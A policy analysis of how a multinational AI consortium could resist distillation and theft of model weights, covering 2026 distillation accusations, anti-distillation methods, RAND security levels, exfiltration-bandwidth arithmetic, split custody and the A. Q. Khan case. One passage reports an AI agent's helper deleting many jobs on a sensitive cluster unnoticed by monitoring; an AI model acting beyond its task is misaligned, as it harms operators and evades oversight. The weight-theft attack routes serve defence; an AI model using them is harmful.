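In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; grading other answers |
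| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding; use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding; use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's share is under 1 per cent, and its 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the 800,000 examples it used to train R1's student models. The other two totals would be enough for several training sets of that size, though a single coding task can take many exchanges.

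Anthropic linked the traffic to the companies through network addresses, account records and, in some cases, information from other firms. It hasn't published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies and supports limits on chip exports to China. But OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month, according to Lawfare, and Google cited one that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

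The US government took up the accusation in April, and on 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also dispute DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

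The advisory names the models each company copied, but some of its dates don't fit. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither was available until later in 2025. DeepSeek had also released the first versions of V3 and R1 by January of that year. It kept updating both, so the accusation may be correct and the dates imprecise. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and AISI was testing K3 in July, so Fable 5's answers can only have influenced the last few weeks of training.

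The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence of state direction.

### The dispute over what distillation explains

China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the United States. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms.

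The ministry is right about distillation as a technique. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and says that frontier laboratories routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Western laboratories also learn from Chinese models, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But while DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. The American complaint also concerns false accounts, and the fact that both sides use distillation doesn't excuse those.

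Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

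An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a prominent American critic of China's conduct in cyberspace, also called it only "part of the reason", according to Just Security.

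The public evidence fits the more modest view better. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens of copied answers would make up less than a tenth of a per cent of its training data. A small amount of good material late in training can matter far more than its volume suggests, as it did for the models trained on R1's outputs, but only if the starting model is already capable. Nobody has published an experiment that trains the same Chinese model with and without answers from American models, which would settle the matter.

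Better defences against distillation may partly test how much Chinese AI progress depends on it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, does not expect the abilities of distilled models to hold up as companies get better at stopping distillation. If Chinese progress continues at the same pace once defences improve, distillation was probably not the main cause.

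The answer affects which members of a Collaborative pose the most risk. A member without strong AI engineers and a supply of chips can do little with a billion copied tokens, whereas one with its own AI industry could use them immediately.

### Defences and their cost to honest users

Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts under false names. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because fraudsters exploited those programmes most often. Honest students and small firms, who are the least likely to have a corporate contract, now face stricter checks too. Checks also affect people in places where a company doesn't sell its model. Lawfare describes a grey market in resold access to Claude, and closing it would cut off the Chinese professors, students and hobbyists who use it as well as the AI companies.

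Usage limits slow down someone copying a model, but they don't identify who is doing it. The traffic Anthropic reported averages only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A limit low enough to stop this copying would make the model useless for much professional work. The American agencies recommend looking at patterns of use instead, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit.

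Operators can also hide the model's reasoning and show only the answer or a short summary. This deprives student models of their best training material. Hiding the reasoning also makes mistakes harder to spot, since a doctor or engineer can't see which assumption led to the answer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) makes the same point about trust. The protection is incomplete. Anthropic reports that both DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude's reasoning in other ways, and when a model works as an agent on a user's computer, the user can see most of its steps anyway.

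Detection systems look for signs that someone is collecting a training set, such as huge numbers of similar prompts on a few valuable subjects from coordinated accounts. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign this way before MiniMax had released the model it was training. To see such patterns, an operator has to keep and analyse records of what people ask, so honest users lose some privacy. Since campaigns can involve several companies' models, operators also benefit from sharing what they find. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

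Copiers are rare among users, so even an accurate detector flags mostly honest users. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990 honest users. Looking for groups of linked accounts instead of single accounts reduces errors, but people still need to review the results before the operator punishes anyone.

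### Changing the answers

Mistakes in identifying copiers matter most when the operator secretly changes the answers. The September advisory recommends giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers, such as ones with shallower reasoning, without telling them. Copiers who knew would look for another way in. The agencies want companies to inform legitimate safety researchers, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers "with no way to know".

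Researchers are trying to make text that people can use but another model can't learn from. Two methods from 2025 often made the text less useful to people too. According to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, one produced ungrammatical reasoning and endless repetition, and the other changed the subject abruptly.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had better results in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They used a second model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning so that it kept its meaning and the correct answer but taught a student model badly. On two sets of mathematics problems, students trained on the rewritten text got fewer than 20 per cent right, and the best version of the method cut accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent. Paraphrasing the text before training made the students perform even worse.

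The teacher's accuracy went up because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. The operator of the strongest model is unlikely to see the same gain, because it has no stronger model to do the rewriting. In the experiment, the teacher was a small model with 7 billion parameters, while the rewriter had 120 billion. The students were even smaller than the teacher. Ma and colleagues mainly tested students trained directly on the teacher's answers, so the method might not stop someone who uses the teacher to grade a student's work.

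Newer proposals try to limit the harm to honest users. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a system that changes only the style of the reasoning, and only when a detector has flagged the request. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims to keep the reasoning useful to readers. Both may reduce the harm from a false alarm, but an engineer checking a repair to a power station still needs reasoning that is clear as well as correct.

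A watermark does less harm to the user, and gives the operator evidence of copying rather than protection against it. Ma and colleagues hid a secret association in 10 per cent of the teacher's answers, so that a student trained on them would respond recognisably to a certain cue. With five test questions, they could identify an 8-billion-parameter student every time, without a false alarm. They needed 20 questions to identify a weaker student almost as reliably. They assumed that the copier used a single teacher, whereas the American agencies accuse Chinese companies of learning from several at once.

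For a Collaborative, watermarking outputs is better than secretly degrading them. A member that discovered its hospitals had been getting worse advice because of a false alarm might never trust the service again. If the operator suspects copying, it can openly slow or pause the suspected accounts and ask the member to explain. This gives a real copier some warning, but it lets an honest member correct the mistake.

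### Why a coalition makes limits harder to set

A Collaborative has to consider what all the accounts in a country could collect together, whereas a company can treat each customer separately. Suppose one member has 5,000 accounts, each capped at 200,000 tokens a day. Together they could collect a billion tokens a day without anyone breaking a rule. At an average of 5,000 tokens per example, they could collect a training set as large as the one used to distill R1 into smaller models in four days.

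The Collaborative should therefore set a limit for each member as well as each account. If an average account in this country actually uses 20,000 tokens a day, its 5,000 users need 100 million. A national limit of 200 million would leave room for busy days and stretch the four days to 20. Individual users could keep their generous caps, since few would reach them on the same day. But a country that suddenly needed more, perhaps during an epidemic or a cyberattack, would have to ask for an increase, and the Collaborative would need staff who could grant it within hours.

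Even that limit would let 73 billion tokens out in a year, and it would do almost nothing to prevent narrow copying. At 1,000 tokens each, the 6,000 examples that worked for Gudibande and colleagues would total 6 million tokens, or 3 per cent of one day's national allowance. Narrow copies can be what a military wants. Researchers linked to China's armed forces widely use distillation to build specialised models they can run locally, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. For dangerous skills, a Collaborative has to rely on its safeguards and give access to very few people, or deliver finished work instead of answers.

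Detection is harder too, because traffic from the services a Collaborative exists to support looks like distillation. A national health line or a math tutoring service sends a model hundreds of thousands of similar questions on one subject. Members could register such services in advance, stating their purpose and expected volume, and let the operator check that the traffic comes from real conversations. A simpler solution is to run these services on older or open-weight models, which members can already copy. The frontier model would then have fewer users and more varied traffic, so a copying campaign would stand out.

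Identity checks also lose much of their value. A company can ask a government to confirm that a person is a real civil servant or student, but in a Collaborative the government that vouches for the accounts may be the one trying to copy the model. The operator should compare traffic across all of a country's accounts, and across members in case two of them work together. It would have to do this without reading more of their confidential work than necessary.

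Some members will have good reasons to distil a model. A health ministry might want a small model in its own language that runs on cheap machines without an internet connection. A complete ban would rule this out and tempt members to distil in secret. The Collaborative could instead either train the small model itself or approve the prompts in advance, and in both cases test the model before handing it over. If the Collaborative rents the teacher model from a company, it would first need that company's permission.

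### Enforcing the terms against a member state

Contract terms place little burden on honest users if they clearly define which kinds of training are forbidden. But since distillation isn't illegal in itself, an operator's complaint usually rests on those terms, which are much harder to enforce against a state than against a firm.

American officials raised the issue of distillation with China at talks in Chengdu in July. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but it made no concrete commitments. The two governments hadn't agreed beforehand on what counted as a violation. A Collaborative can define violations in its membership agreement, while prospective members still want to join.

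Several bodies could then act on a breach:

- The company that operates the model can restrict the accounts immediately. It holds the records, but it is also the injured party, and other members may not accept its word alone.
- A court or arbitration panel can award money. Courts in many countries hear claims against foreign states over commercial contracts, and a member can agree in advance to arbitration. But a case may take years, and no award can make the member forget what its model has learned.
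- The host state can impose sanctions or trade restrictions. It is the most powerful enforcer, but it will also weigh its alliances and its own companies' interests, so it may punish a rival for something it overlooks in a friend.
- The Collaborative can cut the member's allowance or move it to a weaker model, which costs the member something it values and doesn't depend on a foreign court.

The Collaborative is best placed to act first, and an independent technical panel should examine the operator's evidence. The agreement should make each member responsible for every account it sponsors, no matter who misused it. Otherwise the case would depend on whether a government directed a company or merely knew what the company was doing, which the American agencies couldn't establish publicly about China.

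The agreement could also let the panel test models that a member's companies release, with a different watermark in each member's answers so that a copy reveals which member they came from. This would help with commercial models, but not with a copy on a closed military network, which outsiders couldn't query. The Collaborative could rely only on the traffic on its own machines to detect that kind of copying.

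## Protecting model weights held in several countries

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces only an imitation. Theft becomes more tempting as operators block easier ways to copy a model. Anthropic expects the threat to its own weights to grow for this reason, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's risk assessment. A Collaborative should therefore determine how well it can protect the weights before it promises any member a copy.

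### Who might steal weights, and how

The possible thieves include hobbyists, criminal gangs, rival companies, employees with a grudge and national intelligence services. They can reach the weights by several broad routes:

- Remote intruders break into the developer's network, for example with stolen passwords or through flaws in its software.
- Insiders already have access or can get it. Some act for money and others under threat, and an intelligence service can also send its own candidate to apply for a job.
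- Suppliers provide the chips, software, cloud services and contract staff that a developer relies on, so an attacker can compromise one of them instead.
- People who get near the machines can remove equipment or tamper with it. The extreme cases are an armed break-in and a military takeover of the site.
- The systems that serve the model to users must hold the weights while staying connected to the outside world, which gives attackers a permanent point of contact.

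The common scale for judging how well model weights are protected comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed some 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. They listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories, and found real-world examples of most. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, excellent network security doesn't prevent an attacker from bribing an engineer.

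RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Few copies of the weights, all on monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access; two independent layers of security |
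| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how highly the attacker prioritizes the target. A leading intelligence service can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but it reserves its best people and tools for a handful of targets. A model that gave its holder a military advantage could easily become one of those targets.

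RAND's specialists largely agreed on the two lowest security levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to protect against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state operation with top priority. The levels are therefore more useful as a common vocabulary for discussing security than as a guarantee of protection.

### Where developers stood in 2026

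Frontier companies were at roughly SL3, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis of their practices. Anthropic has published the most about its own position. In May 2025, it first activated its ASL-3 protections, which cover weight security as well as misuse, and narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In its August 2026 assessment, Anthropic said it still could not promise to stop those insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer could.

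The August assessment lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, and hourly identity checks for privileged users. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten. This secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work. Anthropic did disclose a gap in its monitoring. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and a helper that the agent had started deleted a large number of jobs. The monitoring recorded nothing, and staff noticed the deletion because the jobs were missing.

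Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5) in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure and knowledge years ahead of the public's. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and started with the slowest tasks, such as constructing buildings and persuading chipmakers to change their designs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

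In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its staff, but had put little effort into comparable physical protection. It aims to harden its systems broadly by July 2027. A Collaborative that signed a contract in 2027 should assume that a major intelligence service could steal the weights if it made them a priority.

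Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But weights have leaked. RAND counts Meta's LLaMA as one case and a Mistral model as arguably a second. Mistral's chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked the model. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, as a Collaborative would if it gave countries their own copies.

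The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. This unauthorised use in 2026 did not expose the model's weights. Anthropic had left the vetting of some 50,000 such workers to its vendors, and admitted that a hostile actor could probably have got hired at one of them.

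The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would also have strong reason to use it in secret.

### How long it takes to copy a model

Weights have one natural protection, which is their size. A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, fills one terabyte if each number takes up one byte. There are eight bits in a byte, so the time needed to send the model out of a building is

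time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second.

Copying one terabyte of weights takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 93 days at one megabit per second. A limit on outgoing data can therefore give defenders months instead of hours to notice a theft.

However, the model's answers to users leave through the same connection. If the model writes 50 tokens a second in each conversation and a token averages four bytes, each conversation needs 1,600 bits per second, ignoring network overhead.

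| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte | Conversations the link can carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 6,250 |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 625 |

A public service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to copy the whole model out in under an hour and a half. A restricted service would need far less. If 20 members each used a national allowance of 200 million tokens a day, their answers would average about 1.5 megabits per second. The operator could cap the link at about 7.5 megabits per second to allow for peaks of five times the average, and a thief who took over the entire link would then need 12 days to copy the model. This is another reason to run health lines and tutoring on older models and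 keep the frontier model for fewer users.

The limit is worth little unless hardware enforces it, because an intruder who controls a machine can switch off a software limit. Thiergart and colleagues propose a device that physically caps the flow, which works even if nobody detects the attempt. They suggest saving capacity by doing more of the work inside the protected area, for example by removing the model's reasoning from an answer before it leaves. This also keeps the reasoning from anyone trying to distill the model. Anthropic has such limits, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the company enforces them in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware.

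RAND's specialists argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic suggests that each side could be right about different services. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) supports the sceptics on file size. It reports that weights can shrink more than sixteenfold with little loss, which would cut the 93 days to less than six. Operators should therefore set the limit based on the compressed size.

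Defenders also have to notice a slow leak before it finishes. One proposed defense is to check that the data leaving the building are the model's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to use such checks to slow secret copying from minutes or hours to days or years. Anthropic reported in October that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, and a drive smaller than a phone can hold a terabyte, so the site still needs searches, guards and a ban on personal devices.

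Serving users also tends to spread the weights over more buildings. Developers usually train models on purpose-built clusters that they control closely, but according to *CloakLM* (2026), they serve users from rented chips, shared data centres and distant locations. The draft SL5 standard largely avoids this problem because it is mainly for a laboratory that uses its best model internally, and it forbids any connection between the protected network and the outside world. A Collaborative exists to serve outside users, so it couldn't adopt the draft unchanged.

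### What a coalition adds

A coalition's most obvious weakness is the number of places that might hold the weights. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack vector, because a thief will target the less secure site if it holds the same file. Each additional custodian raises the chance of a leak and also needs new versions of the model. Ten national sites that replaced their model every three months would need 40 deliveries a year. A tight limit on outgoing data would rule out sending new versions over the network, so couriers would have to carry encrypted drives across borders.

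The staff are harder to vet. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of clearance. The highest requires interviews with the candidate and referees, and nobody below it gets unescorted access. They call this the best approximation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, and leave open whether it is good enough without government help. Governments could help in a Collaborative, but each would work under its own privacy and employment laws, and few would let a foreign service investigate their citizens' finances and families. Members would have to accept one another's clearances, so the least careful member's vetting would set the standard for all of them.

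Members will also want their own people on site. Some of RAND's specialists thought weights could be secure only if the number of people authorised to access them fell to the low tens. Two engineers from each of 20 countries would already make 40. But if the rules require two people for every sensitive action, the mix of nationalities lets the Collaborative pair people from countries that don't trust each other. A single government would then have to recruit another country's citizen as well as its own.

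Inspection creates a similar problem. A member that can't inspect the site has to trust the host's word that nobody is secretly copying or using the model, but every inspector might be a spy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping weights in a few places where another party can check the security, including security against insiders. Inspectors can do much of this checking without going near the weights. They can examine access records, test the device that limits outgoing data, count the drives and check the seals on equipment, using instruments that stay at the site afterwards.

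The hardest problem is that some members are themselves capable of state-level espionage. RAND's scale mostly measures protection against foreign attackers working in secret, and RAND warns that organisations will find security much harder in countries whose intelligence services conduct operations on their own soil. A government that hosts a copy can order the staff to cooperate, control who enters the building or seize the machines. An SL4 rating for a site in a member's capital would therefore be very little evidence that the member couldn't take the model.

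### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Urenco had several of these weaknesses in the 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1969 to enrich uranium together, and each planned to build its own pilot plant, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear organisation. The German pilot plant was built in the Netherlands for political reasons. All three countries eventually had a full plant on their own soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Firms and security services in all three countries therefore handled the enrichment secrets.

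From 1972 to 1975, Khan worked for FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that developed centrifuge technology for the Dutch partner. A secret Dutch inquiry concluded in 1979 that he had been able to gather everything FDO knew about centrifuges, according to Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), an archive on Dutch nuclear history. This probably included the 4M, one of the most advanced designs of the time.

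Frits Veerman, a photographer who worked with Khan, saw secret centrifuge drawings in Khan's home and reported his suspicions. In October 1975 the authorities had Khan moved to less sensitive work but did not arrest him, and he left for Pakistan that December. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said thirty years later that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan alone so that it could watch him. If Lubbers was right, an ally's interest in gathering intelligence took priority over protecting the technology.

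The partners learned of the breach late. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch had kept it from Britain for four years. The prime minister replied that a confidential Dutch report examined how far officials had understood the importance of Khan's activities (Hansard, 1980). The Dutch parliament eventually received a heavily cut version. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, it stated that investigators could not conclusively establish that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets.

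Pakistan built its first centrifuges from a Urenco design called CNOR, and by about 1985 had replaced it with another, the G-2, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). Khan, who had worked for a Urenco subcontractor, gave Pakistan its start and then sold the technology to other countries. In February 2004 he confessed to supplying North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993, though the trade lasted longer. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reports that Libya became interested in a more advanced model in 2000 and ordered parts for 10,000 machines, which began arriving in large quantities in December 2002. Iran had declared some 920 centrifuges of the simpler type.

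The lessons about people and institutions apply well to model weights. The weak point was a supplier, a colleague became suspicious before the security services acted, and the host government had reasons to keep quiet. A Collaborative should hold subcontractors to the same standard as its own sites and give staff a way to report suspicions outside their own country's chain of command. It should also require any custodian to tell all members about a suspected breach within days. Otherwise a host will be tempted to wait until it is sure, as the Dutch did.

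Stolen weights are more dangerous at first than stolen centrifuge drawings. The drawings are useless without special steel, precision parts and years of engineering. Pakistan had to buy much of the steel and parts abroad, which gave other governments a chance to notice and intervene. A thief with enough chips can run a stolen model the same day, and a seller can make perfect copies of it without workshops or ships.

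Model weights lose their value faster than centrifuge designs, however. Urenco's designs from the 1970s were still worth buying in 2000, while a model can fall behind freely available ones within a year. Weights are also large enough that limiting outgoing data can hinder their theft, which was never true of drawings. In this respect, Khan's case is closer to the theft of training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these can be shared in a short conversation or picked up from a glance at a screen.

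### One site, national copies or split custody

Members that want control over the model will ask for a copy of its weights, while those that fear a leak will prefer to keep the weights at a single site. One compromise is to divide custody so that no member can run the model alone.

| Arrangement | What a thief must do | What a host state can do alone | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central site | Succeed at the best-guarded site | Take the model or shut it down | Members depend on the host |
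| A full copy in each country | Succeed at the weakest site | Take its own copy | Every site needs the same high security |
| Encrypted copies with a divided key | Collect enough parts of the key, or reach a running copy | Seize a running copy on its soil | Members must cooperate to start the model |
| The model itself divided between countries | Succeed at every site | Stop the model, but not run it | Slow answers and heavy traffic between sites |

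The Collaborative can divide a key among its members with secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The Collaborative draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two members can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their points, but a single point is consistent with any key. To require three members, the Collaborative uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which too few points reveal nothing about the key.

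Splitting the decryption key among the members protects weights well in storage and in transit. Someone who stole a drive from a courier could not read the weights, and no member could start its copy in secret. But running the model requires the complete key, and the decrypted weights are then in one country, protected only by guards and perhaps sealed hardware. Split keys therefore suit backup copies better than copies in daily use.

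Dividing the model itself avoids this weakness. A model processes each token through a series of layers, so one country could hold the first third of them, another the second and another the last. No site would ever have the whole model, but each token would have to travel around all three. If each leg took 30 milliseconds, the model could generate at most 11 tokens a second in each conversation. The sites would also exchange far more data than users receive. In a large model, the intermediate result for one token might be 10,000 two-byte numbers, or 20,000 bytes, compared with about four bytes for the token's text. A link limited to one megabit per second could carry only six tokens a second for all users together, so the Collaborative would have to give up tight limits on outgoing data to divide the model. A member that stole two thirds of the layers might also be able to train replacements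 for the rest.

The newest model is better kept at a central site with staff from several members, a two-person rule that pairs people of different nationalities, and a divided key for the backups. Members could still use the model from secure offices in their own countries. The draft SL5 standard allows a protected network to include offices in other locations, connected by encrypted links that pass through equipment from two suppliers. A member's grid engineers could work in such an office while the weights stayed at the central site. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, but a compromised link would expose users' questions and the model's answers before it exposed the weights, provided the limit on outgoing data held.

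National copies make sense for older models once outsiders can download a model that is about as capable. If the Collaborative wants protection against the central host, it could add a second full site in another member country. The service could then continue if the first host closed its site, but thieves would have a second site to target and a second government could gain access to the weights.

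## Choosing members and the conditions they accept

Each new member adds to the risks of misuse, copying and theft. But a country that joins the Collaborative has less reason to build its own system, and a body with many members has a better claim to act in the common interest. The founders have to decide whom to admit and on what conditions.

### A club, a coalition or graded membership

A small club might consist of five to ten countries that already share military secrets. A broad coalition would take any country that accepted its rules. In a graded body, many countries would join, but each one's access would depend on the conditions it met.

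| Membership | Security | Legitimacy | Outsiders' incentive to build their own system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club | Strongest against leaks | Weak beyond the members | High for capable countries left out |
| Broad coalition | Weakest, since the least careful member may have full access | Strongest | Low, because few countries are left out |
| Graded membership | Good if few members reach the most dangerous capabilities | Moderate, since lower grades may resent their place | Moderate, and lower if countries can move up |

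A small club is more secure partly because it has fewer members who could leak. If each member has a 2 per cent chance a year of leaking something serious, such as training methods, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* members is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 10 per cent for 5 members and 45 per cent for 30. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, and one careless member could add more risk than ten careful ones.

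Countries that share secrets with each other also tend to have skilled hacking units. Their allies trust them not to pass the model to a rival, but they may still use it for espionage themselves. A small club therefore protects better against leaks than against misuse by its members.

A club also cannot easily claim to act for everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A club can share medicines and software fixes with outsiders, but only its members decide what outsiders get.

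Few excluded countries could respond by building their own frontier model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with GPUs in only 30 countries. Most excluded countries would instead turn to another supplier or an open-weight model. The incentive to build matters mainly for the few countries with enough money, engineers and electricity to try.

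The F-35 fighter programme has three tiers of partner countries, which reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives and how early it gets the aircraft (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). A Collaborative shouldn't base its membership tiers on payment, because a country that pays more isn't necessarily more careful.

The collaborative could tie each level of access to the checks a member accepts. Every member could receive older models and infrastructure support. Members that accepted monitoring could also use the frontier model with its full safeguards. Only named teams in countries that accepted both monitoring and inspection would get the strongest cyber capabilities, but other members could receive finished repairs for their power grids. The criteria should be public, so that each country knows what it must do to gain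 more access.

### Conditions and how to check them

| Condition | How the Collaborative could check it | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | A register of chips, random audits and location checks | Chips that were never registered |
| Security vetting of users and staff | A joint team re-examines a random sample of clearances and compares accounts with staff lists | A spy whose own government vouches for them |
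| Inspection | Inspectors visit at short notice and report every delay or refusal | Sites the member never declared |
| Limits on military use | The operator reviews requests and compares them with the purposes the member registered | Results that a civilian agency passes to a military unit |
| No onward transfer | The operator compares traffic and gives each member's answers a different watermark; inspectors count drives and check seals | Know-how that staff remember, and copies on closed networks |

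Export controls are relatively easy to check because chips are physical objects. Belfield suggests starting with a register of chip sales and transfers, which would need reports from only six companies at first. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and if one disappeared, the last registered holder would be responsible.

Auditors could then inspect a random sample of chips. If a member has diverted a share *d* of its chips, auditors who check *n* of them will find at least one missing with probability 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ. By checking 60 chips, they would detect a 5 per cent diversion about 95 per cent of the time, but a 1 per cent diversion only about 45 per cent of the time. They would need to check about 300 to detect the smaller diversion 95 per cent of the time. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. Audits would be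 less effective against someone who only wanted to run a stolen model, which takes far fewer chips.

A server can also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a puzzle and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A slower reply could mean that someone has moved the chip or only that the network is busy, so it justifies an inspection but doesn't prove that the chip has moved. The method also depends on the chip's identifying key staying secret, and TEE.fail showed that attackers with physical access can extract similar keys from processors.

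Limits on military use are much harder to check. A defence ministry that uses the model to repair its own network is doing military work, and most members would want to allow that. The agreement should therefore ban specific acts, such as designing weapons or attacking another country's networks, instead of trying to separate military from civilian use.

Even under a specific ban, a member could use the model to find a flaw in its own copy of a widely used program, then exploit that flaw in another country that uses the program. The operator would see only ordinary defensive work in its records. One remedy is to require members to report every serious flaw to the software's maker within a few days. The operator would know which flaws the model had found, so it could ask the maker whether members had reported them.

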